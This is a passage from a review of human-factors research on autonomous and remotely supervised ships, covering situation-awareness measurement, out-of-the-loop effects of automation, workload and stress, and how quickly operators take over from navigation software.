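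If the planner chooses again every five seconds, the experimenter needs a log from exactly the right instant. The experimenter also has to decide which differences matter, since a small difference in CPA changes the manoeuvre only near the system's limit. The simulator's record has to be independent of the ship's instruments. Motz and colleagues took their correct answers from the same signals that fed the bridge equipment, which works only while those signals are accurate, because a simulated GPS fault would also appear in the answer key.

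In research on human teams, Moens and colleagues describe "shared" awareness as the overlap between team members' individual awareness. They report that overlap calculated from SAGAT answers predicted how well teams performed. Treating the software as a second team member would extend this method only slightly, but overlap might not predict how well an operator and software perform together.

### Is situation awareness a real thing to measure?

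Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object that "loss of situation awareness" renames an error without explaining it. An investigator finds that an officer turned too late, concludes that the officer had lost awareness, and then uses that loss to explain the late turn. No finding could prove this explanation wrong. The 71% figure quoted earlier from accident reports is open to the same objection.

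Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness can be measured separately from the decision that follows and that it predicts performance. An officer's answers about a situation can be right or wrong because they can be compared with its true state. A freeze test largely avoids circularity because the officer answers before anyone knows how the encounter will end. The evidence that awareness predicts performance is weaker than they suggested. It rests largely on the reviews that appear to be Endsley's, and Moens and colleagues cite a warning that the way significant results were selected in one of these reviews may have exaggerated the effect.

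Stanton and colleagues take a different position, known as distributed situation awareness. They locate awareness in the whole system of people and equipment, where each part holds some of the picture and passes it on when another part needs it. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, states the claim in its subtitle: "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness". On this view, an officer doesn't need to know about all 20 ships that the software is tracking. A difference between the officer's picture and the software's becomes a problem when one has information that the other needs but doesn't receive.

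Dekker and Hollnagel's objection means that researchers can't treat a late intervention as proof of an awareness gap. They have to record the gap first and then see whether a late intervention follows. The distributed view is more useful for choosing which questions to ask, since it focuses on the few differences that could change a manoeuvre. But its usual method is to map who passes what information to whom, which can't show whether the officer took the information in, so researchers still have to ask the officer.

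### What researchers in remote shipping use and lack

*A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026), a January review from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes standard tests as still to be developed. It says these tests should try to reproduce a narrower view, no physical feel of the ship, delayed communication and poorly designed controls. The review isn't a neutral comparison, because it gives particular attention to Fraunhofer's own method. According to Fraunhofer CML's *BEYOND*, that method combines simulator scenarios and SAGAT questions with questionnaires and eye tracking. Without common scenarios and questions, a score of 60% in one study and 70% in another can't show which operators were more aware.

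*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviewed 51 publications from 2010 to 2025 on how teams think and coordinate. Measuring or modelling awareness was a theme in 32 of them, and many relied on freezing a simulator. Josten objects that freezes give snapshots and miss how a team's awareness develops between them. The alternatives include analysing what operators say aloud, which misses what they leave unsaid, and tracing the flow of information, which requires a detailed model of the task.

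Much of this research comes from submarines, nuclear control rooms and aviation. Only three of the 51 publications covered both teamwork between people and autonomous systems and maritime or distributed cognition. Josten screened the publications alone and couldn't obtain 16 reports, so the count may be a little low. The review sorts the existing methods into six families, none of which is designed to ask an operator and a navigation system the same question at the same moment. It calls for long-term tests of the methods in working remote operations centres and for direct comparisons between remote operators and bridge crews.

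## Does an operator's awareness fall when the ship steers itself?

Many human-factors researchers expect an officer's awareness to fall when an autopilot steers the ship. In what they call the out-of-the-loop effect, someone who only watches a controller understands the situation less well than someone who does the controlling, and then struggles to step in when the controller fails. However, awareness could well rise, because handing over the steering gives the officer more time to look around.

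### Why watching differs from steering

Müller-Plath and colleagues describe an operator who loses vigilance because running the ship no longer requires the operator's attention.

An officer who watches the ship steer itself also gets less feedback. An officer steering by hand across a current has to keep correcting, and notices when the corrections get bigger. An autopilot makes the same corrections itself, and the heading on the display looks as steady as before.

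Steering also forces a person to think ahead. To turn at a waypoint, the person at the helm has to know how far off it is and what the new course will be. A supervisor can leave both to the software. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a similar change in air traffic control, where automation would leave controllers to process information passively and watch for failures. If awareness falls mainly because supervisors do less of this thinking, projection (level 3 awareness) should suffer most, because predicting is the part of the job a supervisor can most easily skip.

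Laboratory work supports the idea that operators' awareness falls under automation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. More reliable automation may not help. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, another review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

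### Sixteen students in a Danish fjord

Müller-Plath and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated ship. Their 16 students, half European and half Chinese, took a 75-metre coaster through the Isefjord in Denmark in good weather. They sat in a mock-up bridge in front of a large screen, with a joystick for steering and a tablet as the electronic chart. All sailed the same two routes in the same order, and the researchers randomly assigned which route each student steered by hand and which the autopilot steered. They sailed 3.5 nautical miles of each route, which takes about 23 minutes at the speeds the researchers set.

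The researchers varied workload between two groups of eight by playing sounds that signalled small tasks. Students in the low-workload group heard one sound between freezes, and either ignored it or pressed a button to cancel a fuel alarm. Those in the high-workload group heard two to four sounds. Their two extra tasks were to turn their view through a full circle with the mouse, and to memorise a four-digit number and repeat it a minute later.

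The simulator froze three times on each route, and the students answered seven questions from memory, following the SAGAT method.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What buildings or other structures can you see on the coast ahead? | View outside | Control question |
| How many vessels are in close range (half a mile)? | Chart | 1 |
| What types of vessel are they? | View outside | 1 |
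| What is your position? | Chart | 2 |
| How much water is under the keel? | Depth display | 2 |
| How far is the next waypoint? | Chart | 3 |
| How will you change course there? | Chart | 3 |

Each answer received 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how much any error would matter for safe navigation. With three freezes per route, the total score for each question could range from 0 to 6.

Both the autopilot and the high workload lowered the total score. The p-values below give the probability of a fall at least this large if the autopilot or the workload had no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence of an effect.

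| Score | Autopilot instead of manual | High instead of low workload |
|---|---|---|
| All six navigation questions | p = 0.0008 | p = 0.019 |
| Level 1, perception | p = 0.089 | p = 0.249 |
| Level 2, comprehension | p = 0.238 | p = 0.044 |
| Level 3, projection | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.048 |

On autopilot, awareness fell most clearly at level 3 (prediction), as expected if operators skip predictions when the ship steers itself. At level 1 (perception), the only significant drop was in counting close vessels (p = 0.029). Answers about shore buildings were better on autopilot.

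### Problems with the inference

All these p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test only for a change in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double them. The autopilot results for the total and for level 3 would still be clearly significant, but the p-values would rise to about 0.09 and 0.10 for workload at levels 2 and 3, and to about 0.06 for the vessel count. The researchers also ran 30 tests, so one or two results could have been significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the level 3 result for the autopilot would still be significant, but none of the workload results would be.

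A small p-value doesn't show that the loss of awareness was large, and Müller-Plath and colleagues write that the overall effect of the autopilot "does not seem very large".

The level 3 questions also measure something narrower than projection. Both were about the next waypoint, and the answers were on the chart or easy to work out from it. Students steering by hand had to look them up to make the turn, but students on autopilot didn't need them. The fall in the score might show only that people don't memorise what they don't need. None of the questions was about where another ship was going or how close it would pass, so the experiment can't show that students on autopilot were worse at predicting traffic. It also didn't test whether they would have intervened in time.

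By the end, each student had answered the same questions seven times, including once in training. Müller-Plath and colleagues argue that the students could prepare for the questions, which made their awareness unrealistically good, and that the problem at sea may be worse. Their argument is plausible for the overall scores. The effect of preparation on the difference between manual steering and autopilot is less clear, although students on autopilot had their hands free and should have found it easier to prepare.

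High workload slightly improved the answers about shore buildings, perhaps because one of the workload tasks made students look all the way round. The tasks may also have made students forget answers they had known a moment before, if they were still holding a four-digit number in mind when the screen froze. The researchers report no ratings of how busy the students felt.

Müller-Plath and colleagues found no interaction between workload and steering mode, and conclude that the two effects add up. This matters because the usual argument for automation is that it relieves a busy officer. If it did, the autopilot should have reduced the busy group's awareness less than the other group's, or even improved it. But with eight people in each group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, so the experiment could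 easily have missed a useful degree of relief.

The biggest doubt is whether results from students apply to professional officers. Müller-Plath and colleagues say that their earlier studies found no systematic differences between the two groups. But a student who has just learned to steer probably checks the chart constantly, which would raise the manual score. The effect could be smaller in officers, because they are used to autopilots and their job includes checking the chart while an autopilot steers. It could also be larger, because officers have had years to learn that the autopilot rarely goes wrong, and a watch lasts hours, whereas each run in this study took less than half an hour.

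### The lumberjack effect

Researchers in other fields have debated this question for longer. They use the term "degree of automation", which rises as the machine takes over later stages of the work and gains more authority within each stage. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* lists four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out the action. On a ship, these might be a radar detecting an echo, a computer calculating its closest point of approach (CPA), a planner suggesting a turn and an autopilot making it.

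In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. According to the summary by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, people with more automation performed better and had less work while everything functioned, but they were less aware and coped worse when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

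The evidence that automation reduces awareness was mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no change and two found a rise. The analysis also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of lost awareness, so some of the evidence for lower awareness was really evidence of worse performance. The trade-off worsened most between systems that only analyse a situation and systems that help choose the action. If that holds at sea, a planner that proposes manoeuvres carries more risk than a display that calculates CPAs, even if the planner doesn't steer the ship.

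The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge the lack of studies with real operators in complex settings.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews work through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computer system at three degrees of automation and, for comparison, without its automation. At one point a valve failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

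Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also found similar results when they reanalysed older control-room studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures, although most of the participants were engineers who worked alone. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had dropped out of the loop and flagged 17 probable ones. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

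Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 experiment:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that was helping the crew did not. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the help itself fails.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were. It did not ask what the readings were at that moment.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the effect. They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
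- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The second objection seems the most damaging to the claim that awareness rose. The equivalent on a bridge would be to ask officers whether the closest point of approach matters. Almost all would say yes, including one who didn't know that the ship to starboard would pass at 300 metres.

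The first objection is harder to judge. If a ship's rudder jams while the collision-avoidance software is working perfectly, an officer freed from planning might well deal with the rudder better. Missing a fishing boat is clearly a software failure, but many failures fall in between. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that narrow definitions of automation failure leave out cases that matter. For example, an autopilot that follows a drifting gyrocompass hasn't failed in the narrow sense.

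In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. To address the objection about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). These results make a large effect less likely in their simulator, but they don't address the objection about the awareness test.

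Another study in a realistic setting also favours automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running. Their performance was also most consistent at the highest level of automation.

### What this means for a ship's bridge

Neither body of evidence applies directly to ships. The Isefjord experiment tested the relevant task but used unrepresentative participants, while the nuclear experiments studied trained professionals doing a different job. A control-room crew works as a team and follows written procedures, and one member can catch what another has missed. A ship's officer at night may be accompanied only by a look-out and have no procedure that covers the traffic ahead.

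People seem to lose track only of what automation has made unnecessary for their own task, which would make the results easier to reconcile. Students using autopilot stopped following the waypoints but kept looking at the shore. The nuclear crews still had to understand the plant, and they kept track of what mattered in it. On this reading, an officer whose autopilot only follows a route would stay aware of the traffic, because avoiding it is still the officer's job. If the software also avoids other ships, the officer might lose track of the traffic too. This is a guess based on two very different kinds of study, but a simulator experiment could test it.

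Such a test would need licensed officers, questions about traffic as well as waypoints, and runs long enough for attention to fade. Müller-Plath and colleagues call for a larger sample of experts and suggest that each participant face only one freeze, so that people can't prepare for it. That would be expensive, because if half the officers steered by hand and half supervised, the test would need about 128 officers in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. For comparison, Aylward's mainly qualitative doctoral thesis, *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (2022), drew on 65 bridge officers from projects that ran over five years.

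## Does the gap raise workload and stress?

An awareness gap could strain the operator in three ways. The operator may have to check the system's picture against their own, quickly make sense of a surprise, or return to the traffic after a long idle period and find that the two pictures no longer match. Checking and surprises should lead to overload, while idle monitoring should lead to boredom until something needs the operator's attention.

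### Three routes from gap to load

Checking the navigation software's predictions against their own gives officers extra work. If the software predicts that a ship will pass at half a mile and the officer expects a full mile, the officer has to keep both figures in mind, find out why they differ and decide which to trust, while still watching everything else. Workload should therefore rise with the number of differences the officer notices. Stress won't necessarily rise too, because an officer with 20 minutes to resolve a difference may find the work routine.

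When the navigation system does something unexpected, the officer has less time to do the same work. If the ship turns to port without warning, the officer has to work out whether the software has detected something, misjudged something or failed, while other ships keep moving. This time pressure makes the officer more likely to feel unable to cope. According to *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, highly stressed operators can fixate on one part of a task and overlook the rest, which would make the gap in awareness harder to resolve.

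Idle monitoring creates the gap before the gap adds to workload or stress. Zhang and colleagues note that prolonged monitoring can increase boredom, and a bored officer probably checks the traffic less often, even if the software has been right all night. When an alarm sounds, the officer has to work out the traffic situation again while dealing with a surprise. Under the automation conundrum, more reliable software makes such surprises more likely.

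A gap that nobody notices may cause no stress. Suppose an officer sees a fishing boat ahead and assumes that the software will steer around it, but the software has no track of the boat. The officer stays calm until they realise the mistake, which closes the gap. If the boat is then 0.3 nautical miles ahead, a ship doing 12 knots will reach it in 90 seconds, and the officer's heart rate would jump. A researcher measuring stress would therefore find it low during the gap and high once the gap had closed.

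### A robot that turned for home

The closest thing to a test of whether surprises from automation raise workload and stress took place on land. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) asked 13 French defence staff, all experienced in operating robots, to find a target outdoors and read the messages on it. They worked from a closed room, viewing the area through a robot's camera. The robot drove itself to the search area, and the operator then steered it to the target with a joystick. At that point an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched modes and set off for its base.

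On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the mode display flashed "Supervised", and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The operators had practised this failure and knew that they should let the robot go, but nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. Each time they released the joystick the robot rolled away, so they took control again. All nine said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. The eye tracker did not record any of them looking at the battery icon.

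During this struggle, the nine operators' heart rates averaged 16.8 beats per minute above their resting level, compared with 3.2 for the four who understood what was happening. The nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera picture, and the other four spent 82%. The nine knew something was wrong but not what, and they stopped looking at the parts of the screen where they could have found out.

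This fits the idea that a half-noticed gap causes stress, but doesn't prove it. All 13 operators faced the same event, and the researchers grouped them afterwards by how they reacted. The four who understood what was happening had lower heart rates and looked around the screen more even earlier in the mission, so being calm may have helped them notice the battery. The other nine were also still steering, which takes effort, while the four had let go of the controls. Dehais and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups, because four people were too few, and they measured stress only by heart rate.

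### Harder work without clear bodily stress

Heart rate may also not reveal stress or a rise in workload. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people, 27 of them students, play three four-minute sessions of Tetris. The game stayed easy in one session, stayed hard in another, and in the third started easy and climbed past the hard level. The players also had to switch off five alarms in each session. The researchers recorded brain, heart and skin signals, scores and the players' own ratings.

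| Average result | Easy | Climbing | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started in four minutes (more means worse play) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Self-rated workload, 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Self-rated stress, 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Pleasantness, 1 to 9 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Difficulty clearly affected how people played and felt, and the brain signals changed too. But none of the skin measures differed between the sessions, and no heart measure differed between easy and hard. Only two of the 17 heart measures changed significantly between the first and second halves of the climbing session, and about one would do so by chance.

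Dybvik and colleagues think that the alarms and the prize, a gift certificate worth 1,000 Norwegian kroner for the best player, probably kept bodily stress high in all three sessions. The results therefore don't show that overload leaves the body calm. The researchers write that the experiment "did not separate workload and stress properly" and that they would leave out both the prize and the alarms in a future experiment. The players' own stress ratings did rise with difficulty.

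In the climbing session, activity at the front of the brain fell as the game got harder, perhaps because the players tired or gave up. If the same happens on a bridge, a low reading could mean an officer has too little to do or far too much.

Tetris has some of the time pressure and forward planning of ship handling, and the researchers chose it partly because it needs no specialist training. But it differs greatly from supervising a ship, because a player acts every few seconds while a supervisor may do nothing for an hour. The player also has no automated system to disagree with, so the experiment tests whether hard work causes stress, not whether an awareness gap causes hard work.

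Other experiments also suggest that workload and bodily stress do not always rise together. In *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level*, researchers varied the two separately. People's hearts beat faster in the stressful condition than in the relaxed one (p = 0.05), but a harder task made no significant difference to heart rate (p = 0.58). *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots who reported more mental effort as a mission went on. Their brain, heart and skin signals explained only 2.2% of the variation in those reports. A steady heart rate in a ship's officer would therefore be poor evidence that an awareness gap had not raised the officer's workload.

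### Officers with and without a lookout

An earlier experiment did find signs of stress on a ship's bridge, although it tested a human lookout rather than an autonomous system. Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, evaluated HURID, a framework that uses accident data and risk models to suggest safety improvements. The improvement they tested was adding the lookout to the bridge.

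Researchers recreated an October 2008 collision in a full bridge simulator at the University of Strathclyde. The bulk carrier Wadi Halfa and the cargo ship Scot Isles had collided in the Dover Strait before dawn, in good visibility, with no lookout on either bridge. Thirteen mariners took the Wadi Halfa through the scenario alone. Another 13 had a lookout, the same person each time, who reported every target. The researchers recorded EEG from eight electrodes and calculated indices of workload, stress and attention.

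| Measure | Result without the lookout | p |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload index | Higher | 0.03 |
| EEG stress index | Higher | 0.008 |
| EEG attention index | Lower | 0.01 |
| Reaction time | Slower | 0.01 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | No significant difference | 0.52 |

The officers with a lookout reacted 22.5% faster, and the researchers estimated that having a lookout reduced the probability of a collision by 61.5%. The lookout gave the officer information, which should have improved awareness, but also took over part of the work. The researchers didn't test what the officers knew about the traffic, so they can't tell how much each of these contributed to the benefit.

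The NASA-TLX result fits poorly with the claim about workload. Ronca and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not suit comparisons between different groups of people, but the EEG comparison used the same two groups. The stress index is also uncertain. It is based on high-frequency beta waves at the back of the head, but beta waves also rose with workload in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, so the EEG results for workload and stress may partly reflect the same thing.

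Participants in that remote-operation experiment reported their stress directly, but there were only three of them, and none was an experienced remote operator. They reported more stress in harsh weather and when they had more ships to watch. Stress also rose with radio calls and with a risk of accident, but the researchers concluded that neither effect was significant. The rise for radio calls was 2.7 points, apparently on a seven-point scale. The paper gives a p-value of 0.94 for this rise, but the published t-value implies about 0.09. With three people, even a large effect could fail to reach significance. In the demanding scenario, the weather, traffic, visibility, number of ships, radio calls and accident risk all changed at once, so the results can't show which of them caused the stress.

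### Do awareness and workload move together?

If gaps create work, people with poorer awareness should often report a higher workload. One experiment found this pattern, though with cars and drones instead of ships. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University to watch simulations of a self-driving car surrounded by eight vehicles and a drone surrounded by 14 others at three heights. After about ten quiet seconds, an alert sounded and up to three vehicles or drones closed in. Participants couldn't steer or stop anything, but reported how many were approaching, where they were and in what order they came.

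The drone was harder to monitor than the car. With screens alone, the average awareness score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car, and workload was 5.4 for the drone and 4.7 for the car. Both differences between car and drone were significant across all the displays tested.

Part of this relationship comes from the awareness questionnaire, SART, which automatically gives a lower score when a task is more demanding. Workload correlated with the demand ratings at between 0.55 and 0.90, as expected, because the two scales measure much the same thing. The participants also rated their understanding lower for the drone, which is better evidence of a real loss of awareness, although it is still their own opinion. The analysis didn't score whether they had located the hazards correctly.

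Every participant also did the task wearing a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, with the screens on and with them off. The vest raised awareness scores without significantly changing workload, so higher awareness doesn't always come with lower workload. Wang and colleagues did not measure stress.

Evidence from working officers is more limited and partly points in the opposite direction. Kartoglu, Senol and Kum surveyed 38 certified Turkish officers of high-speed craft for *Mental workload, situational awareness, and safety culture in high-speed craft navigation* (2026), using a version of NASA-TLX, SART and a safety questionnaire. Some parts of workload and awareness were positively correlated. Officers who work harder at watching the traffic may know more about it, or busy waters may demand both more work and more awareness. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations,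 and in the regression neither workload nor awareness significantly predicted the other. The sample was small, and the survey didn't compare the officers' picture of the situation with that of any navigation system.

### Boredom and sudden demand

At least one careful experiment found evidence against the idea that automation bores operators. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* compared manual and partly automated driving on real roads, with a large sample of younger and late-middle-aged motorists, and found strong evidence that arousal and mental demand were the same in both. However, these drivers were new to partial automation and may have watched it closely for that reason, so the result may not apply to a ship's officer who has spent many quiet nights with the same software.

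Short experiments can't easily reproduce that night. The participants at Cranfield waited about ten seconds for each hazard. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes a much closer test, in which 32 participants monitored simulated ships for either five or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. Even 30 minutes is an eighth of a four-hour watch.

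Average workload would hide a sudden jump from idleness to overload. If an officer's workload is 10 out of 100 for 58 minutes and 95 for the next two, the average for the hour is only about 13.

### Measured and inferred links

Researchers have measured several links in the chain from gap to stress, but mostly in separate experiments and with different kinds of people.

| Proposed link | Evidence |
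|---|---|
| Harder work makes people feel more stressed | Measured in Tetris players and three simulated remote operators |
| An officer without a lookout has a higher EEG stress index | Measured in 26 mariners, with no autonomous system |
| Harder monitoring goes with lower awareness ratings and higher workload | Measured for cars and drones, partly with overlapping questions |
| Unexplained behaviour by a machine causes stress | Suggested by heart rates in nine robot operators, with no conflict-free comparison |
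| Checking the system against one's own picture adds workload | Inferred |
| An unnoticed gap causes no stress until the operator discovers it | Inferred |
| Hours of idle monitoring at sea end in sudden overload | Inferred |

None of these experiments both varied the awareness gap and recorded stress. Dehais and colleagues came closest, but they gave every operator the same conflict. Ronca and colleagues varied the help an officer received, and Dybvik and colleagues varied the difficulty of a game.

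A direct test would keep the traffic and the ship's manoeuvres the same for everyone. Half the officers, chosen at random, would see the software's planned turn in advance, and the other half would discover it when the ship began to turn. Before the turn, the researchers would ask all the officers what they expected the ship to do, to confirm that the gap existed. They would then record when each officer noticed that the ship was doing something else. If stress rose only after an officer noticed, and only in officers who had expected something else, the gap would be the likely cause.

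## How quickly and how well do operators take over?

Workload and stress matter on a bridge mainly if they make the operator act late or do the wrong thing. An intervention has five steps. The operator notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do, takes control and gives the order, and waits for the ship to respond.

In a handover, the system asks the operator to take control, while in a takeover the operator notices the need and takes control unasked. Zhang and colleagues describe two matching roles for remote operators. One stands by until the system asks, and the other follows the navigational information and judges when to step in. In a handover, an alarm alerts the operator that they are needed, but they still have to find out what it is about. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the unsafe actions an operator could take and found that they were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

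### Where a gap costs time

Suppose a ship is doing 12 knots and will reach a drifting fishing boat, one nautical mile ahead, in 300 seconds. The software hasn't detected the boat. One officer knows this, and another assumes the software will steer around it. The times below are invented.

| Step | Knows the software has missed the boat | Assumes the software will turn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the need to act | 10 s | 150 s |
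| Understand the problem | 10 s | 40 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 20 s |
| Take control and order the turn | 10 s | 10 s |
| Ship moves clear | 90 s | 90 s |
| Total | 130 s | 310 s |

The officer who knows about the problem has almost three minutes to spare. The other is ten seconds too late, after spending half the available time waiting for a turn that would never happen. The ship needs 90 seconds to move clear, so the officer must order the turn within 210 seconds of the start, not 300. The time budget ends at that deadline, and an operator must complete the first four steps before then.

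A gap can also lead to a fast but wrong intervention. If the software turns to starboard to avoid a ship that the officer hasn't seen, the officer may notice the turn at once, decide it is a mistake and steer back into danger. An officer who is wrong about the active mode may choose the right manoeuvre but use a control that has no effect in that mode. Both officers would score well in a study that recorded only reaction times.

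In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz consider an officer who stays on board to take over from an autonomous system when it needs help. They argue that the officer needs an advanced interface to gather all the required information, so the design should focus on helping the officer understand the situation.

### Gamers and navigators in Trondheim

The most detailed experiment on these steps took place at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people supervised simulated passenger ferries from a control room ashore. Each did a handover and then a takeover. The researchers varied five things:

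- skill: 16 licensed navigators and 16 regular video gamers
- monitoring time before the event: 5 or 30 minutes
- number of ferries: one or three
- time available: 20 or 60 seconds
- decision support: present or absent

People performed worse when they had three ferries, had only 20 seconds, or lacked decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The length of monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Everyone did the handover before the takeover, so a difference between the two could reflect practice from the first emergency.

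In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at a collision scenario from the experiment. The ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a canal at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry's software correctly slowed to a stop to let it pass. But this left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots, and the software could not deal with both. The operator had to press a button to take control and move the ferry with a joystick.

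An operator could easily misread this situation. The ferry stopped for the first boat, as it should, so the software could have seemed to have everything under control.

When the decision support was on, it displayed a request to take over, which made the event more like a handover. The table shows how many operators took control before the second boat would have hit the ferry.

| Ferries supervised | 60 s, with or without request | 20 s, with request | 20 s, without request |
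|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Three | 100% | 75% | 0% |

Available time had the clearest effect on how soon people took over (p < 0.0001), followed by the request (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035). Monitoring time (p = 0.16) and skill (p = 0.99) had no significant effect.

These percentages are rough. If the 32 people were spread evenly, each combination of conditions in the table's 20-second columns had only four people, so 75% means three people. That would make six late takeovers in all, but Cheng and colleagues mention ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Veitch's 2023 dataset contains the raw simulator data, so other researchers can recalculate the percentages.

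The result for skill doesn't prove that seafaring experience is useless either. With 16 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The task may also have suited gamers, since participants steered a small, slow ferry with a joystick and needed little knowledge of the COLREGs. Navigators might do better in a busy strait, where they would have to anticipate what several ships will do.

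### In time, but too close

Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely even if it came one second before the collision, so they also measured its quality. They rated the quality as adequate if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres.

Sixty seconds looks less adequate by this stricter standard. Cheng and colleagues fed the results into a Bayesian network, which estimated the chance of a takeover that was both timely and far enough away at 69% when operators had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds.

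Pressing the button in time did not guarantee that operators would manoeuvre well, and many struggled. The model rated only 12% of manoeuvres as adequate, 75% as inadequate and 13% as failures, and three operators collided after taking control. To count as adequate, a manoeuvre had to keep both boats more than 15 metres away, and the operator had to describe a plan afterwards. Boats in a narrow canal may often pass closer than that without danger, so an "inadequate" manoeuvre was not necessarily a near-crash.

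Unexpectedly, among the operators who took control before a collision, those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept both boats at a safe distance more often than those who had monitored for five. With 20 seconds available, half did so after 30 minutes of monitoring and none after five. With 60 seconds, a third did so after 30 minutes and a quarter after five. The groups are tiny and leave out everyone who had already collided, so this is not evidence that longer monitoring helps, but the experiment also poorly supports the claim that half an hour of watching ruins a takeover.

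The results also can't be scaled up directly to a cargo ship. A boat doing 5 knots covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds and 150 metres in 60. An 8-metre ferry can start moving almost at once, while a large ship may take minutes to turn or slow down. Sixty seconds was enough for every operator to take control in the canal, but on a large ship a takeover might come too late unless it happened early in that minute.

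### Captains called to the bridge

On some future ships, the person who takes over may not be in the room when the alarm sounds. A small crew could rest while the software navigates, much as engineers already do on ships with unattended engine rooms. The closest equivalent today is when the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a survey published in September 2025, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until the call. The master then has to reach the bridge, work out what is happening and take charge. Thirty-eight of the 47 had been called in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

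| Average, as recalled by the masters | Latest emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
| Time budget | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |

On average, this left the masters seven minutes in the latest case and five in the most stressful one to decide, act and wait for the ship to respond. These averages hide the dangerous cases, because some masters said they generally needed as much as ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available in the most stressful calls. More experienced masters did not report needing less time.

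Nine masters said they needed five minutes, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are relatively fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time (18 × 5/60). If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks by 3 nautical miles before the master is ready to decide.

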